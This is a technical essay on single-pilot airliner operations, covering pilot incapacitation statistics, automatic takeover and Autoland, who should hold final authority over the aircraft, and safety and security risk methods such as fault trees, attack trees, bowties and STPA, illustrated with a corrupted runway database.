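When one of two pilots is incapacitated, the other takes over. In the 1980s, US investigators recorded 51 cases of pilot incapacitation on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *D-8 Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*). Passengers occasionally survive when a lone pilot is incapacitated. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) describes a King Air C90A that a passenger landed safely in 2024 after the pilot's fatal cardiac arrest.

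The most widely cited rate comes from DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher (2004), in *In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots*, an FAA study of the years 1993 to 1998. They found 39 cases in which a crew member could no longer perform any duties, in 85,732,000 flight hours:

39 ÷ 85,732,000 ≈ 0.45 per million hours,

or one case in about 2.2 million hours. EASA's project reports quote this figure inconsistently. The main text of Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024), in *D-5 Report on pilot incapacitation management*, gives 0.45 per million hours, but its conclusion gives 0.45 per ten million, and the later report on single-pilot flights repeats the second version. The original count shows that "per million" is correct, so the other version understates the risk tenfold.

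The FAA rate is per aircraft, and each aircraft had at least two crew members, so the rate for one pilot would be half that or less. However, the FAA figure omits most partial incapacitation, which airlines do not report systematically. Roelen and colleagues surveyed 6,300 European pilots, whose answers implied that a pilot takes over from a totally incapacitated colleague about once in 10,000 hours, some 220 times the FAA rate. That average is hard to believe, because one pilot's answers implied more than 13 such takeovers a year and many respondents counted fatigue as incapacitation. The FAA study probably missed some cases, but its rate is a better guide to heart attacks and seizures.

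Medical standards for airline pilots rely on a second pilot being present. A common rule tolerates a 1% risk of incapacitation per year, or about 1.1 per million hours (0.01 ÷ 8,760). According to Roelen and colleagues, the rule assumes that a second pilot cuts the risk by a factor of 1,000. Taken at face value, that factor means an automatic system replacing the second pilot could fail in no more than one of every 1,000 incapacitations.

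Real crew members may not meet that standard. DeJohn and colleagues describe 800 simulator exercises in which the pilot flying became subtly incapacitated at a critical moment. Observers judged that two of them, or one in 400, would have ended in a crash, even though the crews knew an incapacitation was coming. When an aircraft system also failed, the figure was eight in 500.

### Detecting that a pilot cannot act

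Airline crews learn to suspect incapacitation when a colleague does not respond properly to two verbal communications. In an older simulator study of subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took 1.5 minutes on average to notice, and a quarter of the sessions ended in a simulated crash. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck say detection must be almost instantaneous close to the ground, so an automatic system would have to be faster there than the pilots in that study.

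| Method | Sign of trouble | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-rate sensor | The heartbeat stops or changes | Movement, talking or electromagnetic interference can disturb the signal |
| Eye tracker | The eyes close or stare | Sunglasses, changing light or a turned head can hide the eyes |
| Activity monitor | The pilot stops using switches and controls | A healthy pilot may have nothing to do, and a confused one may keep pressing buttons |
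| Dead man's switch | The pilot stops operating it | A collapsed body can hold it down, and a drowsy pilot may operate it out of habit |

Boeing already offers an activity monitor, which displays a message when the crew has not touched certain controls for a set time. Airbus worked on a similar device in the early 2000s, but a trial on 28 flights showed that pilot inputs alone were not enough to detect fatigue reliably. Inputs can also be misleading in a medical emergency. An activity monitor would have registered one captain in the FAA study as active during a stroke, because the captain twice applied take-off power on a taxiway before the first officer shut down the engines.

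Designers can combine detectors, but this forces a choice. Suppose that each of two independent detectors misses 10% of collapses. If either one can trigger a takeover, the pair misses only 1%, but false alarms roughly double. If both have to agree, false alarms become much rarer, but the pair misses

1 − 0.9² = 19%.

Neither arrangement comes close to a failure rate of one in 1,000. An attacker who can disturb the sensors could also make a healthy pilot appear unconscious or an unconscious one appear well. Privacy is another obstacle, since European law restricts the use of medical data and pilots may refuse to be monitored.

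### False takeovers

Collapses are so rare that even a good detector would mostly react to healthy pilots. One false alarm per 100,000 flight hours is ten per million. If the detector catches every real case and each alarm leads to a takeover, the FAA rate gives

10 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 22 false takeovers for every true one.

An airline flying a million hours a year would have ten false takeovers a year and one true takeover about every two years. This result depends heavily on the assumed rate of incapacitation.

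| Source of the rate | True cases per million hours | False takeovers per true one |
|---|---|---|
| FAA study | 0.45 | 22 |
| FAA study with EASA's mistaken units | 0.045 | 220 |
| EASA estimate of sudden, complete incapacitation, pilots aged 55–64 | 0.06 to 1.04 | 165 to 10 |
| EASA pilot survey, total incapacitation | 100 | 0.1 |

A warning before the takeover would give healthy pilots a chance to cancel false alarms. If they cancelled 99% of them in time, the ratio based on the FAA study would fall from 22 to about 0.2. But the delay could be fatal near the ground, and a hostile pilot could cancel the takeover too. A healthy pilot might also be unable to respond, like the Chautauqua Airlines captain who had to break down a lavatory door when its latch failed.

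A false takeover that works properly would cause a needless diversion, not a crash. False takeovers would be more dangerous if an attacker could trigger them on many aircraft at once, or could also influence where the aircraft go.

### From takeover to landing

When the system takes over, an incapacitated pilot's body may be pressing on the controls. In one of the FAA's cases, a Boeing 737 first officer had a seizure during an approach, pushed the right rudder pedal fully down and slumped over the control column. The aircraft was turning and had descended to 1,000 feet above the ground by the time flight attendants pulled the first officer away and the captain could recover. Software can't pull a pilot off the controls, so it would have to be able to ignore the pilot's inputs. An attacker would need the same function to lock out a healthy pilot.

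In eMCO, the automation would keep the aircraft safe until the resting pilot arrived, which could take several minutes. The automation would have to start an emergency descent if the cabin lost pressure, because a person above 35,000 feet has about 15 seconds of useful consciousness. It would also have to follow collision warnings and deal with an engine fire without shutting down the wrong engine. Some of these functions already exist, but in eMCO nobody would be there to question a false warning.

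With only one pilot on board, the system also has to choose an airport and land. A false report of a runway closure could then rule out the best airport, or false position data could disrupt the approach. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that the aircraft would need almost full autonomy, leaving the pilot mainly to monitor it and make decisions in unforeseen situations.

### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

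Some small aircraft can already complete this whole sequence. A pilot or passenger can start Garmin's Autoland with a button, and it also starts by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft for a set time or the cabin loses pressure. It chooses an airport, broadcasts its intentions, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. US and European regulators have both approved it for the PC-12 PRO (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). More than 2,500 aircraft now carry Autoland, but Daleo found only one recorded activation in a real emergency (2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*).

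AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the operator's account of an automatic landing on 20 December 2025. The King Air had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. Autoland and a related emergency descent function engaged automatically, and the aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

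Neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said the pilots chose to leave Autoland on and monitor it, ready to take over. Their reasons included cloud, mountains, icing, the unexplained pressure loss and the system's "binary (all-or-nothing)" design. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* confirms that a pilot can switch Autoland off.

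Autoland nevertheless broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. The tower controller treated the aircraft as unable to communicate and closed the airport to other traffic. A nearby pilot heard someone who seemed to be wearing an oxygen mask report the pressure loss on the emergency frequency, then heard nothing more from them. The controller was therefore handling a real emergency with false information about the crew. Aviation voice radio has no authentication, so anyone able to imitate such a broadcast might be able to close an airport for a while.

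The official statements give much less detail than the operator's. The FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with controllers, confirmed that Autoland had activated and announced an investigation. The NTSB was still considering whether to investigate (AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*). Neither agency described the pilots' condition or their reasons for leaving the system on, so those details come only from the operator.

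The flight shows that Autoland can land an aircraft in a real emergency in difficult weather. It was a weaker test of the steps before landing. Cabin pressure triggered the system, so it did not have to recognise an unconscious pilot. AvBrief says the flight was from Aspen to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan, so Autoland may have picked the planned destination.

The small number of activations is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. If the fleet had flown a million hours in total (a guess), one false takeover per 100,000 hours would have produced about ten. But pilots can cancel an activation, and a cancelled one might never become public.

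### How far an override would have to reach

Autoland leaves a conscious pilot in charge. A system that could stop a hostile pilot would be far more invasive, as Driscoll explained in *Cyber Safety and Security for Pilot Assistance*, a presentation of work done for NASA by Honeywell, which now leads DARWIN.

To guard against every hostile act by a pilot, an override would have to do more than intercept the signals between the pilot's controls and the wings and tail. It would also have to reach the aircraft's electrical power, fuel, trim, landing gear, brakes, thrust reversers, de-icing and airspeed probe heating, because a pilot can endanger the aircraft through any of these.

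Circuit breakers show how difficult this is. A breaker has to open if a short circuit could start a fire, but has to stay closed if essential equipment needs the power. Two breakers in series can still cut the power if one sticks closed, but the power fails if one sticks open. Two in parallel keep the power on if one sticks open, but can't cut it if one sticks closed. Tolerating one failure of either kind takes four breakers in place of each one, and an airliner has a great many.

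The override's computers would need similar redundancy. Driscoll expected them to meet the flight-control standard of about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. A faulty part might send different information to different computers and make them disagree. To tolerate one such fault, a system needs at least four separate sections and three independent communication paths.

Driscoll sketched two designs for the override, one with a central unit wired to every system and the other with a network of small controllers, one at each system. Fitting either to existing aircraft would be too invasive and expensive, and the cost would be high even in a new design. Either would also create a path into nearly every system on board, which the separation of aircraft networks is supposed to prevent. Driscoll warned that the override could become a single point of failure for the whole aircraft.

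### A co-pilot on the ground

A remote co-pilot could watch several flights and give one full attention when its pilot needs help. Assigning a ground pilot to each flight would save little money, because the airline would still be paying two pilots per flight. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck identify two unsolved problems with ground support: the security and reliability of the link, and the performance of a ground pilot who may be bored for hours and then suddenly overloaded.

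**Delay** limits what the ground pilot can do. The encryption that protects the link adds to it. AES, a common cipher, works on blocks of 128 bits, so the equipment may have to wait for a whole block, and the data that start the cipher and check the message might add another 64 bits. On a slow link that carries 2,400 bits per second, chosen for illustration, this takes

(128 + 64) ÷ 2,400 = 0.08 seconds

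in each direction, and acknowledgements can double it. A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, adds roughly half a second to the round trip. A ground pilot could choose an airport despite these delays, but could not safely steer an airliner onto a runway in gusty wind.

In practice, ground controllers should send brief orders, such as a new destination, and let the onboard automation fly. This tolerates delay well, but it also makes forgery more powerful, because one accepted message could redirect the flight, whereas an attacker steering by hand would have to keep the link working throughout.

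Designers need to decide in advance what the aircraft does after a **loss of link** with the ground, and an attacker can exploit whichever rule they choose. If the aircraft lands automatically whenever the link fails, an attacker can force it to land by jamming the link. If the pilot keeps control instead, jamming removes the protection against a hostile pilot. When the pilot is unconscious and the link is down, the aircraft has to land itself, so a ground pilot cannot be the only backup. The link may also fail while the pilot is out of the cockpit. Driscoll points out that pilots often leave to investigate something abnormal, such as smoke, and the same problem could cut off communication with the ground.

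One ground pilot can reasonably cover several aircraft if emergencies are independent, because pilots on different aircraft will rarely collapse at the same time. But jamming across a region, or a fault in software the aircraft share, could make all of them need help at once.

Keys and insiders are harder to deal with. A secure link needs secret keys, but airliners cross countries with different encryption laws, and some governments want access to keys for investigations. Each additional organisation that holds a key gives somebody another chance to steal or misuse it. Encryption also cannot stop a ground pilot with legitimate access from misusing it.

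Driscoll argued that ground staff might be more likely than pilots to turn hostile, because they would not die in the crash, and that they could crash more than one aircraft. No data show that ground staff are more likely to turn hostile, but their ability to crash more than one aircraft is a real difference from pilots. The presentation's example of insiders with a grievance is the striking US air traffic controllers who became "phantom controllers" in 1981.

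Two independent ground crews who both had to approve a takeover would stop a single rogue. They would need separate links, and a takeover would be possible only when both links worked. If each worked 99% of the time, independently, both would be available

0.99² ≈ 98%

of the time. Two ground crews would then be doing the work of one cockpit crew, and although they could divide their time among a few aircraft, Driscoll doubted that this would pay.

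### Who has final authority

A second pilot cannot always stop a hostile colleague. In 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings A320 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain. Schmid and Stanton (2019) modelled both pilot incapacitation and murder-suicide for an airliner with a reduced crew. The two cases call for different rules because a hostile pilot will resist a takeover, unlike one who has collapsed.

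The rule for who has final authority over the aircraft has to be the same in every situation. Driscoll argues that if the pilot had final authority in normal flight and the ground or the automation had it in an emergency, somebody would have to decide which situation the aircraft was in, and whoever decided would have the real authority.

| Final authority | Attack it stops | Attack it admits |
|---|---|---|
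| Pilot | A compromised assistant or ground station, if the pilot notices and can disconnect it | A hostile pilot, or an intruder who controls the cockpit |
| Ground | A hostile pilot or intruder, while the link works | A rogue insider, a stolen key or a forged command |
| Automation | A hostile pilot even without a link, and a rogue ground station | Altered software or false sensor data that nobody can override |

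Leaving final authority with the pilot looks like the smaller risk until somebody can show that an override, which would let the ground or a computer lock the pilot out, is very hard to compromise. Pilots have deliberately crashed airliners, whereas no cyberattack on avionics had been publicly confirmed as of July 2025, but airliners do not yet have such an override for attackers to target. A flaw in an override could also affect a fleet, while a hostile pilot can crash only one aircraft. However, leaving final authority with the pilot offers no protection from a hostile pilot flying alone.

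A narrower override might prevent some deliberate crashes without taking over the whole flight. Fighters such as the F-16 have a system that automatically steers away from the ground when a collision is imminent, and the US Air Force has tested a version for less agile aircraft. Roelen and colleagues suggest such a system for eMCO flights over very high terrain, in case the pilot is incapacitated and the aircraft loses height. If a hostile pilot could not switch it off, it might prevent a dive into a mountain, but it would not stop the pilot from cutting off the fuel. It would also be vulnerable to spoofing. The Boeing 777 crew who heard a false "pull up!" at 32,000 feet could judge the warning for themselves, but an automatic system using the same position data might have made the aircraft climb.

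## Standard methods for assessing safety and security risk

Before regulators approve an assistant, an override or any other system that could endanger a flight, the manufacturer has to assess how it might fail and how someone might attack it. Engineers use separate methods for the two. They assess safety mostly by estimating how often equipment will fail by chance, and security by estimating how difficult an attack would be.

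A hypothetical threat makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose an assistant uses an airport database to recommend diversions and to check whether the aircraft can stop on the runway. Someone alters one entry to list a 1,800-metre runway as 2,800 metres long. Months later, an airliner with a hydraulic fault needs 2,200 metres to stop, and the assistant recommends that airport.

### Grading failures by their effects

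Safety assessment starts with the aircraft's functions, such as measuring airspeed or finding a diversion airport. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers work out how each function could fail and how that would affect the aircraft and the people on board. They call each such effect a failure condition and grade its severity. The table shortens the definitions in Roelen's *Baseline Risk Assessment Framework* (2023), which follow European certification guidance, and adds the usual targets for large aircraft.

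| Severity | Typical effect | Target per flight hour | Development level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly more work or smaller margins, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | So much work that the crew may make mistakes or leave tasks undone, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B |
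| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

A catastrophic failure condition must also never result from a single failure, however unlikely.

The development level sets how thoroughly engineers must specify, review and test the software and electronics. Engineers need this level because software has no failure rate in the ordinary sense. It doesn't wear out, and a programming error gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions occur. In a consultants' study of aircraft design and security for EASA, the autopilot is an example of a level A function, fuel management of level B and cabin announcements of level C.

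A failure is often more dangerous if nobody knows about it. *An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems* (Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi, 2026) graded an inaccurate angle-of-attack reading as major, but an angle-of-attack error without a warning as catastrophic. If the assistant stopped giving advice, the pilot would have to look up airports another way, which might be a minor failure condition. But if nobody noticed a false runway length in the airport database, the aircraft could run off the end of the runway at speed, which engineers might grade as hazardous or catastrophic.

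Removing a pilot can also change a failure's severity grade, which depends partly on crew workload. A failure that gives two pilots significantly more work is major, but the same failure is hazardous if it would overwhelm a single pilot, and the target is then 100 times stricter.

### A fault tree for the wrong runway

A fault tree shows which combinations of events could cause a failure condition. Engineers start with the failure at the top and work down to its causes, connecting them with gates. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. If the events under an AND gate are independent, their probabilities multiply.

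In the runway example, the top event is a landing on a runway that is too short, with no warning. Suppose this requires four things to go wrong:

- the assistant gives a false runway length (1 in 100,000 flight hours)
- the first pilot fails to notice that the chart shows a different length (1 in 10)
- the second pilot also fails to notice (1 in 10)
- a separate overrun warning system fails to sound (1 in 100).

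With these invented figures, and assuming independence, the rate is

0.00001 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000000001,

or one in a billion flight hours, which just meets the target for a catastrophic failure condition. Small changes to the design make a large difference.

| Design | Calculated events per billion flight hours |
|---|---|
| Two pilots, separate chart and warning system | 1 |
| One pilot, separate chart and warning system | 10 |
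| Two pilots, but 5% of the database errors also reach the chart and the warning system | about 500 |
| One or two pilots, with the chart and the warning system both using the assistant's database | 10,000 |

In the last design, the pilots have nothing to compare the false length with, and the warning system calculates that the aircraft will stop in time, so one database error defeats every safeguard. Even if only 5% of errors spread this way, they account for nearly all the risk.

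A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of events that can cause the top event. The first design has a cut set of four events. The last has a cut set of one, so it breaks the rule against single failures regardless of the probabilities. Nanda and colleagues found 12 minimal cut sets for the two most severe failures of their stall protection system. One was a failed angle-of-attack sensor and a failed actuator, the device that pushes the control column forward.

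The size of a cut set is often better evidence than the calculated probability because it doesn't depend on guessed failure rates, but the drawing still has to be accurate. An analyst who didn't know that the chart and the warning system shared a database would draw them separately and still calculate a probability of one in a billion. Safety engineers therefore also search for common causes of failure, such as shared power, software or data.

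The pilots' 1-in-10 figures would be unusual in a real certification. The guidance generally lets engineers assume the crew will respond correctly if the failure is apparent and the response doesn't take exceptional skill. That assumption is reasonable for an engine fire, but without evidence from tests, engineers should not assume the pilot will catch a plausible false runway length.

Roelen's framework, which NLR developed for EASA's study of eMCO, was designed to use such evidence. It describes events in cruise as sequences, such as a fuel leak followed by the crew noticing it, and gives each step a probability that depends on the steps before it. Analysts can then compare the sequence for one pilot with the sequence for two. The framework's 26 scenarios include one for security, which covers bombs, hijackers and unruly passengers, but none for cyberattacks.

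Hazard assessments and fault trees can also miss problems that occur when nothing has broken. When Nanda and colleagues analysed the same stall protection system with STPA, they found nine dangerous commands, involving timing or interactions between parts, that both earlier analyses had missed. A database that promptly returns a false number is a similar problem, because the hardware and software are working as designed.

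### The airworthiness security process

The industry has a parallel process for assessing deliberate attacks. ED-202B, a European standard from October 2024, sets out the process, and ED-203A, from June 2018, gives methods for carrying it out. The American standards body RTCA publishes counterparts in its DO-326 and DO-356 series, and regulators accept these documents as a way to meet their security rules. The main steps for the airport database would be roughly as follows.

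1. **Scope.** The engineers list what needs protection and every connection to it, including the data supplier, the airline's server and the laptop that loads updates. They also record what they expect others to protect.
2. **Threat conditions.** They identify the harmful effects an attack could have and grade them on the same scale as accidental failures. An unnoticed false runway length has the same severity whether an attacker or a typing error caused it.
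3. **Scenarios.** They describe how somebody could bring about each effect. An outsider might break into the airline's server, or an employee of the supplier might change the entry before the supplier signs the file.
4. **Effectiveness of protection.** They judge how difficult each scenario would be with the planned safeguards, considering the skill, equipment, inside knowledge and access it would take.
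5. **Acceptance.** They compare the difficulty with the severity. If a catastrophic effect would be too easy to cause, they add protection and assess the design again.

Safeguards need assurance too, because a signature check that accepts false signatures is useless. The study for EASA explains that ED-203A uses security assurance levels to set how rigorously engineers must develop a safeguard, and that these levels depend on the development level of the function the safeguard protects.

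Linking the security assessment to the safety assessment is sensible, but one wrong severity grade can then weaken both. For example, engineers might grade false advice from the assistant as minor because the pilot makes the final decision. The assistant's software development and security would then be less rigorous. But if a lone pilot usually follows the advice, the real severity may be much higher.

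### Difficulty instead of a failure rate

A count of past sensor failures gives some indication of future failures because sensors fail for physical reasons that change slowly. Attackers, however, learn from failed attempts and can share what works. An undiscovered flaw causes no attacks, but the attack rate could jump on the day somebody finds it.

As of July 2025, no attacks on avionics had been publicly confirmed, so a rate based on confirmed attacks would have been zero, which is not a sound basis for aircraft design. CANSO's *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment Guide* (2023) notes that some industries are replacing probability with an assessment of the threat.

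FAA researchers have used the attacker's ability instead. Venetos (2020), in *Aircraft Systems Information Security / Protection (ASISP) R&D*, describes a method with five levels of adversary:

1. novice or intermediate
2. proficient
3. organised group
4. lesser nation state
5. greater nation state.

The method is a research tool, not a regulatory requirement, and the FAA and its partners have applied it to systems such as ACARS and the FMS. Analysts begin with STPA-Sec, a security version of STPA, to find the dangerous commands. They then draw an attack tree, which resembles a fault tree but shows the steps an attacker would take. If all the steps are necessary, the attack needs the highest level among them. If the attacker can choose between routes, it needs only the lowest:

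AND = highest level, OR = lowest level.

In the presentation's example, the attacker wants to activate a malicious flight plan. Creating the plan takes an organised group (level 3), while defeating the check on flight plans and attacking the network each take a proficient attacker (level 2). The attacker must complete every step, so the whole attack scores 3, the level of the hardest step. The analysts plot this score against the severity of the effect, and an attack that is both easy and catastrophic needs attention first.

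Suppose an outsider would need level 4 skills to get a false airport database file past the signature check. A dishonest employee of the supplier might need only level 1 skills, because the supplier would sign the altered file as usual. An attacker can use either route, so the overall threat scores 1. Stronger signatures would not change that score, but having a second person check each change to the runway data might.

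Extra safeguards count differently in fault trees and attack trees. In a fault tree, if two independent safeguards each miss one random error in 100, together they miss one in 10,000. In the attack tree, two safeguards still score 2 if a proficient attacker could defeat each of them. This avoids giving unjustified credit for several weak safeguards, but it ignores the extra time the attacker needs and the greater chance of being discovered. The scores also become outdated, even if the aircraft doesn't change, because a new hacking tool could let a novice do what once took an organised group.

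Some researchers still calculate probabilities, because they want to combine attacks with faults. Jahn, in *A Framework for Quantifying Safety-Critical Threat Scenarios Using Bayesian Networks*, joins fault trees and attack graphs in a network of conditional probabilities. If an attacker has two independent ways to reach the database, with success probabilities of 10% and 20%, then

chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.2) = 28%.

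When a component fails or somebody finds a new vulnerability, the software recalculates the risk and the shortest time an attack would take. This is useful because an attack might succeed only after a fault, such as the failure of the only independent backup.

The weakness is in the inputs. Jahn assumes that the attacker's abilities stay the same during an attack, and that success against one system does not make the same exploit more likely to work on another. Suppose an aircraft has two copies of the airport database with the same software, and an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into each. The assumption gives

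0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

for both. But if the method that opens the first copy always opens the second, the answer is 10%.

### Bowties and the European study of aircraft design

A bowtie diagram shows the causes and consequences of an event. The event in the middle, called the top event, is the moment when control is lost but no harm has yet occurred. Threats are on the left, with preventive barriers between them and the top event. Consequences are on the right, with recovery barriers that could still prevent or reduce the harm. The diagram can also show conditions that weaken a barrier, called escalation factors.

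For the airport database, the top event could be the start of an approach to the short runway. Preventive barriers would include access controls at the supplier, digital signatures and a comparison with the previous version of the data. Recovery barriers would include the pilot's chart, the overrun warning and a decision to abandon the landing. An insider would be an escalation factor for the access controls, and fatigue would be one for the pilot's check of the chart.

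The consultants working for EASA chose bowties because non-experts can easily understand them. They drew diagrams for ten types of threat to large airliners, from bombs to electronic attacks. One example they gave of an electronic attack was loading a corrupted database into the FMS, which is close to the assistant's case. They identified preventive measures including separate network domains, limited access rights and duplicated systems that use different technology. The recovery barriers include crew alerts and standards for flight instruments.

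The study concluded that the design specifications had no substantial gap, but it did not assess procedures, training, air traffic services, line maintenance or data providers. It therefore left out the places where somebody would probably corrupt the airport database. It also considered electronic attacks only on functions at development levels A and B. An assistant that only gives advice might be at a lower level and therefore outside the study.

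The choice of top events also matters. The study used eight, including mid-air collision and collision with terrain, but not running off a runway. It assigned electronic attacks to "aircraft upset", in which the aircraft departs from its normal flight parameters. That category doesn't cover an aircraft on a stable approach to a runway that is too short.

The specialists the consultants surveyed were less reassuring. Depending on the type of threat, between 32% and 79% thought protection had some gaps. For three types, including electronic attacks, between 29% and 55% saw major gaps. The specialists were rating the whole system of protection, while the conclusion concerned only the aircraft's design, so the two results are compatible. Most specialists also thought security measures belonged mainly on the ground, which makes the exclusion of ground organisations more important.

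### Attacks that spread between organisations

A false runway length could pass through several organisations before it reached a cockpit. *Risk impact pathway analysis (RIPA)* (Faraji, Mouratidis and Al Zakwani, 2026) criticises conventional risk assessments for examining components in isolation and neglecting how problems spread between them. In September 2025, an attack on the supplier Collins Aerospace disrupted several major European airports while passengers at others noticed nothing, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The disruption was on the ground, but it shows that the harm from an attack on a supplier depends on who uses its services.

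The EU project SEC-AIRSPACE set out to model such cascades in air traffic management. It builds on SecRAM, the security risk method that most European air traffic research projects use. An analyst first lists the primary assets, which are valuable services and information, and then the supporting assets, which are the hardware, software and people that the primary assets depend on. In the example, the runway data is a primary asset, and the supplier's server and staff are supporting assets.

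SecRAM gives analysts spreadsheets of typical assets, threats and vulnerabilities. *Towards cybersecurity risk assessment for future ATM* reports that many projects struggle to find the relevant entries, and that the lists are rarely updated and focus on technical parts. An analyst who relied on an old list might overlook an onboard assistant. The SEC-AIRSPACE team merged several sources, including a NASA classification, into a larger catalogue.

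To follow an attack from one system to the next, Dambra, Boonsong and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling and analysing cascading effects of cyberattacks to ATM systems*, introduced a measure called Dependency Risk of Attack. They applied it to an example with three systems and concluded that traditional methods may underestimate the true vulnerability. A simpler calculation, which is not their formula, shows how this can happen. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that somebody alters the runway data at the supplier, a 50% chance that the airline's checks miss the change and a 40% chance that the false entry then reaches an assistant that uses it. The chance of an attack by this route is

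0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4%.

If the chance of a direct attack on the assistant is 0.1%, an assessment of the assistant alone would miss most of the total, which is about 0.5%. Tracing the data can also show that a cross-check is not independent. If the airline's dispatcher uses the same supplier, a pilot who calls to confirm the runway length may get the same false figure.

The project tested its ideas on new air-ground communication links and on virtual control centres, which separate controllers' workstations from the data services they use. Neither case centres on a cockpit assistant, so an analyst would have to add one to the model. Evidence that the method works is also limited. *Air Traffic Management Security in the Digital Age* (2025) describes a version of SecRAM with cascades and a web-based tool, which the team was still validating with exercises and experts.

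### Adaptive software and a lone pilot

No single method covers every step from the altered database entry to the landing. The table compares what each method is likely to show about the corrupted database and what it can miss if the assistant learns from experience or the pilot is alone.

| Method | What it shows | What it can miss about adaptive software | What it can miss about a lone pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
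| Hazard assessment | The severity of an unnoticed false length | New kinds of error after retraining | Extra workload, if the grade assumes two pilots |
| Fault tree | The shared database behind several safeguards | Errors with no known failure rate | Whether anything prompts the pilot to check |
| ED-202B and ED-203A | The routes to the database and the strength of its protection | Misleading data that arrive through normal use | How persuasive the false advice is |
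| Bowtie | The barriers before and after the approach begins | Changes in how well a barrier works | Barriers that depend on the same tired person |
| Cascade model | The supplier, airline and aircraft that share the data | False lessons that remain after a correction | Whether the pilot believes the result |

Analysts can reduce some of these gaps by using results from one method in another. A cascade model might show that the chart and the assistant share a supplier, and the fault tree should then show a single cause. Simulator trials could measure how often lone pilots notice a false runway length, which would provide the probability missing from Roelen's event sequences. That probability would apply only to the kinds of error and conditions tested.

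Software that keeps learning is harder to assess because it may have changed since the analysis. CORDIS reports that SEC-AIRSPACE planned a way to reassess risks as its models change, but a new assessment still requires somebody to notice that the assistant's behaviour has changed.

Suppose the assistant learns from the recommendations that pilots accept. Several crews in lighter aircraft, which can stop within 1,800 metres, accept the airport with the false runway length and land without trouble. The assistant then ranks that airport higher for everyone, and may continue to do so even if the supplier later corrects the runway length.

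This is a loop in which the assistant influences the pilots and their choices influence the assistant. Fault trees and attack trees run in one direction, from causes to effects. Jahn's software also requires a network without loops, so an analyst would have to split the loop into separate steps before entering it and could easily overlook how each uneventful landing strengthens the error.

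## Analysing pilot, assistant and aircraft as one control system

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from control loops, such as the one between an assistant and the pilots it learns from. Analysts ask which commands could lead to an accident, who or what might give them, and why they might seem right at the time. Analysts can find dangers that arise even when every part works as designed, but the method doesn't show how likely they are.

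### From losses to constraints

Engineers have traditionally broken a complicated machine into parts, examined each part separately and combined the results. As Leveson and Thomas explain in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), systems theory developed after the Second World War because machines were becoming too complex for this method. STPA applies the theory to safety by treating an accident as a control problem, in which someone or something that could have kept the system safe gave a dangerous command or failed to give a necessary one.

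Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, set out the four steps of the standard method.

1. **Purpose.** Analysts list the losses that nobody will accept, such as deaths, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. **Control structure.** They draw every controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a computer, with the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. Each controller also has a process model, its picture of what it is controlling. For a person, this is a set of beliefs.
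3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous not to give it, to give it, to give it too early, too late or out of order, or to stop too soon or continue too long.
4. **Loss scenarios.** They work out why a controller might give the unsafe command, or why a correct command might not take effect. From each scenario they derive a constraint, a requirement that would prevent it or limit the harm.

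An unsafe control action always includes its circumstances. If a command were dangerous in every situation, designers would simply leave it out.

William Young and Nancy Leveson extended the method to cover deliberate attacks and called the result STPA-Sec. It keeps the same steps but adds attackers to the possible causes considered in the last one. STPA-Sec starts with the loss and works backwards, whereas a conventional security review often starts with the weaknesses of each component. A presentation from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, uses the FMS as its example. The FMS must supply the aircraft's position and route without interruption from departure to destination, so an attack matters if it stops the FMS from doing so.

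*A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2017) applies STPA-Sec to military drones. For a reconnaissance drone, two commanders and two designers first agreed with an analyst on what the mission needed and which outcomes were unacceptable. In another of the team's examples, an attack on a sensor hides friendly troops from the operator of an armed drone, who then orders a strike on the area they are in. The decision is reasonable given what the operator can see, so better training in when to fire would not prevent the strike.

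Carter and colleagues argue that analysts can ignore a weakness that has no effect on the mission. This saves effort, but it is safe only if the diagram is complete. Analysts who forget a connection could dismiss a weakness that does affect the mission.

### An example: a route entered too early

This example is the author's illustration, not a published analysis. An airliner is in cruise with one pilot at the controls and a line of thunderstorms ahead. The air traffic controller has cleared a new route around the storms, but the aircraft may turn only after it passes waypoint NORDA, because another aircraft is crossing at the same level. The assistant reads the clearance and works out the route. After the pilot approves the route, the assistant enters it in the FMS at the right moment, and the change takes effect at once.

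The losses are death or injury and damage to the aircraft. Three hazards could lead to them:

- H1: the aircraft comes too close to another aircraft or the ground
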